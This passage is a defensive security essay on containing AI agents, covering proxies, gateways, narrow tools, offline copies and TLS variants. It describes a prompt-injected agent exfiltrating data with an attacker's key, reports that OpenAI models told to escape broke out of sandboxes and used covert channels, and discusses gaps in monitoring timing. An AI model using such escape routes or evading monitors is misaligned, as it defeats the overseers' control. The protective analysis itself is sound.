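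Layers help most when they fail independently. Suppose a hijacked agent has a 2% chance of getting past the proxy and a 2% chance of getting past the firewall beyond it (both figures are invented). If the two are independent, its chance of getting past both is 2% × 2% = 0.04%. But if both run on the same machine and a single flaw disables them both, the second layer adds almost nothing. Neither layer helps with traffic that neither one checks, such as name lookups.

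#### A stored copy of the web

Kahn (2026) concluded in *OpenAI pauses training a second time* that the September incident showed the August improvements were not enough. OpenAI acknowledged a gap in its network restrictions and stopped training its most capable models until it had confirmed that the gap was fixed and tested the system further.

OpenAI then removed live internet access from this training. Its *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on October 23, describes offline environments with several layers of isolation. Kitson (2026) explains in *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models* that the models now use a stored copy of the web. OpenAI says it can't yet isolate the environments completely because some monitoring and testing still need outside connections. Anthropic has also turned off live web access for its internal evaluations.

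OpenAI tested the new barriers by telling its strongest models to break through them. The tests used hundreds of billions of tokens. Some models escaped their sandboxes. Others communicated between machines that were supposed to be isolated, using the kind of covert channel that Lampson described in 1973. OpenAI added systems to detect such channels and contributed security fixes to several open-source projects, including the Linux kernel and gVisor.

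gVisor was one of the three standard components Anthropic had found dependable, so those fixes qualify its good experience with them. Kitson doesn't say how serious the gVisor flaw was or whether any model escaped through it. But a component can withstand every attack for years and still contain flaws that a more capable attacker will find. OpenAI expects that future models may discover weaknesses nobody knows about yet.

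#### How much of this suits a company's agents

OpenAI says its research environments differ from its customers' settings, partly because a model in development may not have finished its safety training. A company using a released model therefore faces a different risk, and cutting off internet access would make many agents useless.

Some tasks can still run offline. A coding agent could work from stored copies of its libraries and documentation. Even the sales agent might need no network access in its sandbox if one ordinary program copied the sales figures in and another uploaded the finished spreadsheet to a fixed folder in the company's tenant. The agent loop would run outside the sandbox and handle the connection to the model, as it did in the later version of Cowork. A hijacked agent could still put the wrong data in the spreadsheet, but it couldn't choose where the file went.

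This wouldn't work for an agent that has to choose which websites to read or services to contact. A company could put such an agent behind a proxy and a second barrier, and keep it away from the most sensitive files.

### What isolation hides from security staff

Isolating an agent can also block the company's own monitoring. Many companies install endpoint detection and response (EDR) software on their computers to watch running programs for signs of an attack. When businesses evaluated Cowork, their security teams asked why EDR couldn't see inside it. Anthropic explains that the entire virtual machine looked like one opaque process to EDR. The software could detect that Cowork was running but not what the agent was doing.

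Anthropic responded by letting administrators retrieve event logs afterwards, which it admits isn't the same as live monitoring. Logs also don't expose a successful prompt injection if the hijacked sales agent shares the spreadsheet from the company's own account, because they record a successful, authorized request with nothing to mark it as theft. Anthropic therefore prefers to inspect what a tool returns before the model reads it, although this adds delay and doesn't catch everything.

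Logs are more trustworthy if the agent can't change them. Claude Managed Agents keeps its record of each session outside the sandbox, so a hijacked agent can't alter that record. However, the customer can delete a session along with its entire history. Pluto Security recommends that companies archive sessions instead and restrict who can delete them.

When Cowork's tool servers moved out of the virtual machine, their traffic no longer passed through its network controls, but EDR could presumably monitor them like any other program on the computer. Cowork tasks have since moved to Anthropic's servers, where EDR run by the user's company can observe even less. The company's security staff therefore depend on whatever records Anthropic provides.

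OpenAI's monitoring had a gap for a different reason. Before the July incident, OpenAI concentrated on monitoring the work it considered most dangerous and didn't cover every training run in which a model used tools. The system it described in August covers all such training and testing for its more capable models. Detectors examine the model's internal activity as it produces each token and pass anything suspicious to more thorough automated investigators. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of the system detecting a concern. If the alert is among the most serious and staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the work. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of running the models it covers.

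An hour is quick for an investigation, but an upload can take only a few seconds. This kind of monitoring can shorten an escape and help the company find the flaw, but it can't replace a network that blocks the transfer. According to Kitson, OpenAI says its monitoring now catches every attempt to get around its security. The company can verify this for the models it told to escape, but its count would leave out any attempt that nobody noticed.

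For the sales agent, strong isolation is probably worth the loss of EDR inside the sandbox. The agent has a short allowlist, and a proxy that handles all its traffic can record every request as it happens. The choice is harder for an agent that works mostly through tools outside the sandbox, because the proxy's log would leave out most of what it did. The company then needs live monitoring wherever the tools run, and should be wary of hosted tools whose providers don't offer it.

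## Can agent requests be checked without intercepting TLS?

Many agent requests can be checked without intercepting TLS. A corporate proxy intercepts TLS because it handles browsers and apps that other companies built to connect directly to websites. A company that runs an agent usually controls the agent's software and can configure it to send requests openly to a checkpoint, which then needs no imitation certificates. But the checkpoint covers only the programs and services the company has set up this way, and in most of these designs it still reads the data.

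### A local gateway

A local gateway receives the agent's request and opens the only TLS connection to the outside service. The sales agent's upload would work like this:

1. The company gives the upload program the gateway's address in place of the storage service's.
2. The program sends its request to the gateway, which can read it because the gateway is the intended recipient.
3. The gateway checks the request and adds the company's key.
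4. The gateway connects to the storage service over TLS, checks the service's certificate, and forwards the upload.

If the program reaches the gateway over a network, that connection needs TLS too, but the gateway can use an ordinary certificate for its own name. The sandbox doesn't need to trust an interception root certificate, so there is no signing key that an attacker could steal and use to impersonate any website. The gateway still has to check the service's certificate properly, which many interception products failed to do.

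Claude Code supports this arrangement for its requests to the model. According to Anthropic's guide to secure deployment, one setting sends these requests to the company's gateway in readable form. The usual proxy settings only create an encrypted tunnel. Anthropic's *Connect Claude Code to an LLM gateway* says that Claude Code then logs in to the gateway with a company credential instead of the developer's personal Claude login.

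A gateway could close the route that researchers used to steal files through Anthropic's own domain. Once model requests go through the gateway, the sandbox no longer needs direct access to api.anthropic.com, and the company can remove that domain from the allowlist. If the domain stays on the allowlist, a hijacked agent can still bypass the gateway and use an attacker's key to steal files.

The most reliable way to prevent this is to give the agent's container no network access. Anthropic describes a container whose only way out is a Unix socket (a local channel that programs open like a file) connected to the proxy. *Aegis OS* (2026), a design for running coding agents, also uses Unix sockets. One sandbox can see the sockets of others, so each connection must also include its own sandbox's random token, which prevents a hijacked agent from using another agent's permissions.

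A gateway works only with programs that let the company change the address they contact. In the sandbox described in *Steerability via constraints* (2026), the network proxy filters by hostname without decrypting traffic, while a separate layer reads the traffic to the model. The usual software for that layer didn't support Claude Code on a subscription plan, so the developers wrote a small interception script for it.

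The company also has to keep the gateway running, because the agent can't reach the model without it. Anthropic's rollout instructions require an HTTPS server at the exact address developers will use, a credential for the model provider, and rules for routing each model name.

### Narrow tools

The company can replace the agent's network connection with a few functions that run outside the sandbox. The sales agent might get one called "upload the quarterly report", which takes only a file. The function's code chooses the storage service, the account and the folder. A prompt injection could still make the agent upload the wrong file, but the agent couldn't use an attacker's key because the function doesn't accept one.

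*AgenticOS* (2026) proposes building a whole system this way. Agents would call functions such as FetchJSON, UploadArtifact and SendMessage, and a gateway would handle TLS and hold the credentials. The gateway would also pad outgoing messages to standard sizes and control their timing, to limit covert channels. Each function's arguments still need checking, because an agent could send the sales figures to anyone if SendMessage accepts any recipient.

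Anthropic's guide compares custom tools with TLS interception. A custom tool makes its own authenticated requests, so it works without interception, but each service needs its own tool. An intercepting proxy handles any web service without new code, but someone has to manage certificates. The sales agent needs only a few functions, so custom tools suit it well. They are harder to use for a coding agent, which runs package managers and test programs that expect a normal connection.

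Tools also protect nothing if the agent has another route to the network. *aiAuthZ* includes a program that scans an agent's settings and reports an error if the agent has built-in shell, file or web tools that overlap with the gateway's. The paper ranks this check as its weakest safeguard against bypassing the gateway. It ranks cutting off every other network route higher, and keeping all secrets on the gateway highest. That ranking makes sense for protecting secrets, but cutting off other routes matters more for the spreadsheet because it is already in the sandbox.

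### Credentials tied to a machine or key

A credential tied to a private key, like the key-bound tokens in *AI Identity*, is useless to someone who copies only the credential. Mutual TLS is another way to tie a credential to a key. Both the client and the server have certificates, and the client signs the handshake with its private key. The service can then issue a token that it accepts only over connections made with the client's certificate. If the private key is in a security chip or on a gateway outside the sandbox, a hijacked agent can't copy it.

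Narasimha recommends mutual TLS between agents, their gateway and their tool servers. The certificates can come from SPIFFE, a standard for giving each program a verifiable identity. Narasimha also recommends short-lived tokens that name their intended service. If that service tries to use the token at another service, the other service should refuse it.

None of this would have stopped the attack on Claude Cowork, which used the attacker's own credential. A private service that accepts only the company's certificates would refuse an outsider, but a shared storage service has to accept all its customers, including the attacker.

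Mutual TLS also conflicts with interception. The client signs its handshake with the proxy, so the proxy can't reuse that signature in a separate handshake with the server. The company must either exempt the service from decryption or move the client's private key to the proxy.

### Checks by the service itself

Tenant restrictions usually rely on an intercepting proxy to add their header, but a local gateway can add it without interception because it writes the outgoing request itself. An AWS endpoint policy doesn't need a header.

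Narasimha describes a check that still applies if an agent bypasses its gateway. The server that controls a Kubernetes cluster can apply special rules to requests from agents. For example, it can refuse to shut down every copy of a program. The same rules would apply to an attacker who stole an agent's token and contacted the server directly.

The company has to trust each provider to make these checks, and each provider can check only the requests it receives.

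### Offline copies

If the agent has a local copy of what it needs, it may not need to contact outside services. OpenAI used a stored copy of the web in training, and a single code repository is much easier to copy. In *Steerability via constraints*, the sandbox has read-only access to the developer's repository, and the agent makes its own copy to work on.

To let finished work out, *Concepts for Securing Agentic AI Coding and the Terok Environment* (2026) puts a local repository between the agent and the public one. The agent can save and merge changes there, and a person reviews the result before forwarding it. The agent never contacts the public service, so it can't choose which account to use there.

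The reviewer then has to check what leaves, and could miss a secret in a large change. The local copy may also hold more than the agent needs. Anthropic warns that even a read-only code folder can expose credentials, and suggests copying in only the source files the task requires.

### TLS that admits a proxy openly

Researchers have also tried to change TLS so that a proxy can take part without impersonating anyone. *Challenges in Network Management of Encrypted Traffic* (2018) sets out the principle that both endpoints should be able to see the proxy, and that it should act only if both endpoints' security policies allow it.

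#### mcTLS

*Multi-Context TLS (mcTLS)* (Naylor, Schomp and colleagues, 2015) divides a connection into parts with separate keys. For a web request, the parts could be the request headers, request body, response headers and response body. The client and the server each create half of every key. They send the proxy their halves only for the parts it may use, and the proxy needs both halves to read a part. A bank's server could therefore keep out every proxy by withholding its halves.

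Separate keys control reading and writing. Each piece of data carries three authentication codes: one that only the endpoints can produce, one that proxies with write access can also produce, and one that any permitted reader can produce. An endpoint can check these codes to tell whether a proxy changed the data and whether it had permission to do so.

This would suit the sales agent's upload, because the company's proxy could read the header that contains the credential and check the account without seeing the sales figures. To add the company's key, the proxy would also need permission to change the header. But Naylor and colleagues assume that every participant follows the protocol, and a company can't assume that a program controlled by a hijacked agent will do so.

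The researchers compared a prototype with ordinary interception. With the prototype, servers could open 23–35% fewer connections per second because they had to distribute extra keys. The proxy could handle 45–75% more because it no longer took part in two full handshakes. Web pages loaded about as fast as with ordinary interception once the researchers turned off a network setting that delays small messages, though they simulated the page loads with a simple client rather than a real browser.

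#### maTLS and mdTLS

A later protocol, maTLS, is designed to let the client verify the whole route. Each proxy has its own certificate, recorded in a public log. The client can check the encryption on every stretch of the connection and see which proxy changed a message. This addresses a central weakness of ordinary interception, which is that the client learns nothing about the connection beyond the proxy. In tests, maTLS took about 10 to 33 milliseconds longer than ordinary interception to load a small page.

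In *mdTLS*, the website's server signs a statement authorizing each proxy, so proxies don't need certificates from an outside authority. The paper reports about 39% less computation than maTLS. That figure comes from counting mathematical operations, and it applies only when there are many proxies. From the paper's tables, the totals for N proxies are:

- **maTLS:** 8,832 + 8,832N
- **mdTLS:** 8,832 + 5,376N

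With one proxy, the saving is 3,456 ÷ 17,664, or about 20%. The count also includes issuing the proxies' certificates. In maTLS, a proxy can reuse its certificate for many connections. mdTLS does much of the equivalent work during the handshake, so the totals don't show that it would connect faster.

#### Adoption

The main obstacle is that the storage service would have to support the new protocol. *Zero-Knowledge Middleboxes* (Grubbs, Arun et al.) considers such changes incompatible with widespread adoption. It points out that only 51% of TLS servers supported TLS 1.3 in January 2022, nearly four years after that version was completed. Naylor et al. (2017) designed another protocol, mbTLS, to work with existing servers, but it relies on special hardware to protect the data at the proxy.

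mcTLS did lead to a published specification. ETSI, a European standards organization, based its TLMSP protocol on mcTLS but changed it so much that the two are incompatible. ETSI has also released reference code. However, TLMSP builds on TLS 1.2, the previous version of the protocol, and a company can use it only with services that have adopted it.

The IETF, which maintains TLS, objected in its *Liaison statement* to ETSI's calling a related protocol "eTLS", because the name could confuse people about the protocol's security.

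### Proving that a request follows the rules

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing why. Grubbs and colleagues used such proofs to let a proxy enforce rules on traffic it can't read:

1. The client opens an ordinary TLS 1.3 connection to the server.
2. It sends the proxy a proof that ties later proofs to that connection's secret key, without revealing the key.
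3. For each request, it sends the encrypted data and a proof that the hidden content follows the company's rules.
4. The proxy checks the proof and forwards the data, or blocks it if the proof fails.

Step 2 prevents the client from proving something about a harmless message while sending a different one. The server receives normal TLS traffic and needs no changes.

In the first version, the client took about 14 seconds to generate the proof needed when opening a connection and 3–8 seconds for each later proof. It also had to store hundreds of megabytes. The proxy could check a proof in 2–5 milliseconds.

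Zhang, DeStefano and colleagues, in *Zombie*, made this much faster. Their main idea uses the way TLS can encrypt a message by combining it with a random-looking string, called a pad:

encrypted message = pad ⊕ message

The pad doesn't depend on the message, so the client can do the slow work of proving the pad correct before it knows what it will send. For domain name lookups, this cut the added delay to about 250 milliseconds, while an ordinary lookup takes about 20 milliseconds in total. The proxy could check at best 380 lookups a second.

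Searching larger messages for sensitive data was much slower. With five of Microsoft's DLP rules, proving that a 2,000-byte message was clean took 6.4 seconds and 10 GB of memory on a 16-core machine. At that rate, a 1 MB spreadsheet would take about 53 minutes.

An account check might need a proof about only a short header, which should take far less computation, but neither paper tested this. Zhang and colleagues' system can also remove the delay by letting traffic through and checking the proofs afterwards, but this doesn't help against theft.

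These proofs are most useful when the network's operator shouldn't see the content, as on a public network. A company that owns both the spreadsheet and the proxy gains less from them. Grubbs and colleagues also deliberately left some ways around the rules open, because they didn't want to build a tool for censorship. A hijacked agent might use one of these, such as a second layer of encryption inside the request.

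### What interception costs

Interception remains attractive because it works with unmodified services and with tools the company didn't write, but it takes work to maintain. Every program that keeps its own list of trusted certificates needs the proxy's root certificate added to that list, or it will reject the connection. *Claude Code Proxy Setup*, a vendor's guide, warns of "cryptic SSL errors" and silently dropped connections when any part of the setup is wrong. It lists at least six domains that Claude Code has to reach.

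Some programs also ignore proxy settings. Anthropic's guide gives the example of the built-in web request function in Node.js, a common system for running JavaScript. Redirecting traffic at the network level sends these programs' requests through the proxy anyway, but the programs still have to trust the proxy's certificate.

A developer can make the errors disappear by turning off a program's certificate checks, but the program will then accept an impostor's certificate as well as the proxy's. A good proxy still checks the real server's certificate, but if someone later runs the program without the proxy, that check is lost too. An agent told to fix a failing connection might make the same change. The company can make this less likely by putting the root certificate in the sandbox template, and can test that the agent's tools still refuse bad certificates.

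Interception also gives the proxy's operator every password, key and file in the decrypted traffic. Naylor and colleagues criticize this all-or-nothing access because most proxies need only part of the data. A local gateway also reads each request in full, but only for the services the company routes through it. In either case, the company should keep credentials and file contents out of the logs unless it has a specific reason to store them.

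Staff also have an interest in this, because an agent's traffic can include their prompts, emails and documents. In a US survey cited in *mdTLS*, more than 70% of employees believed hackers could exploit middleboxes, and half thought their personal information could be at risk. *Challenges in Network Management of Encrypted Traffic* accepts that an employer may set the policy, but argues that users still need to know about it. Many countries also have laws on monitoring staff. A company can run agents on a separate network so that it can check their requests without decrypting its employees' browsing.

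### Which options can recognize a foreign account?

The table assumes that an agent sends a request with an attacker's key to a domain the company has approved.

| Option | Can it recognize the foreign account? | Whom or what the company has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Domain filter without decryption | No | The filter, and every account on the domain |
| Intercepting proxy | Yes, if it checks credentials | The proxy, its signing key and its operator |
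| Local gateway | Yes, for requests sent through it | The gateway and its operator |
| Narrow tools | No need, if the agent can't supply a key or choose the account | The code of each tool |
| Credential tied to a machine or key | No, it protects only the company's own credential | The service, and whatever holds the private key |
| Check by the service | Yes, if the service supports it for keys and tokens | The service |
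| Offline copy | No need, because the agent can't reach the domain | Whoever prepares the copy and reviews the results |
| mcTLS, maTLS or mdTLS | Yes, if the proxy may read the credential and the service supports the protocol | The proxy, for the parts it can read |
| Zero-knowledge middlebox | Possibly, but the published tests covered other rules | The proof system and the rules, but not the proxy's operator with the content |
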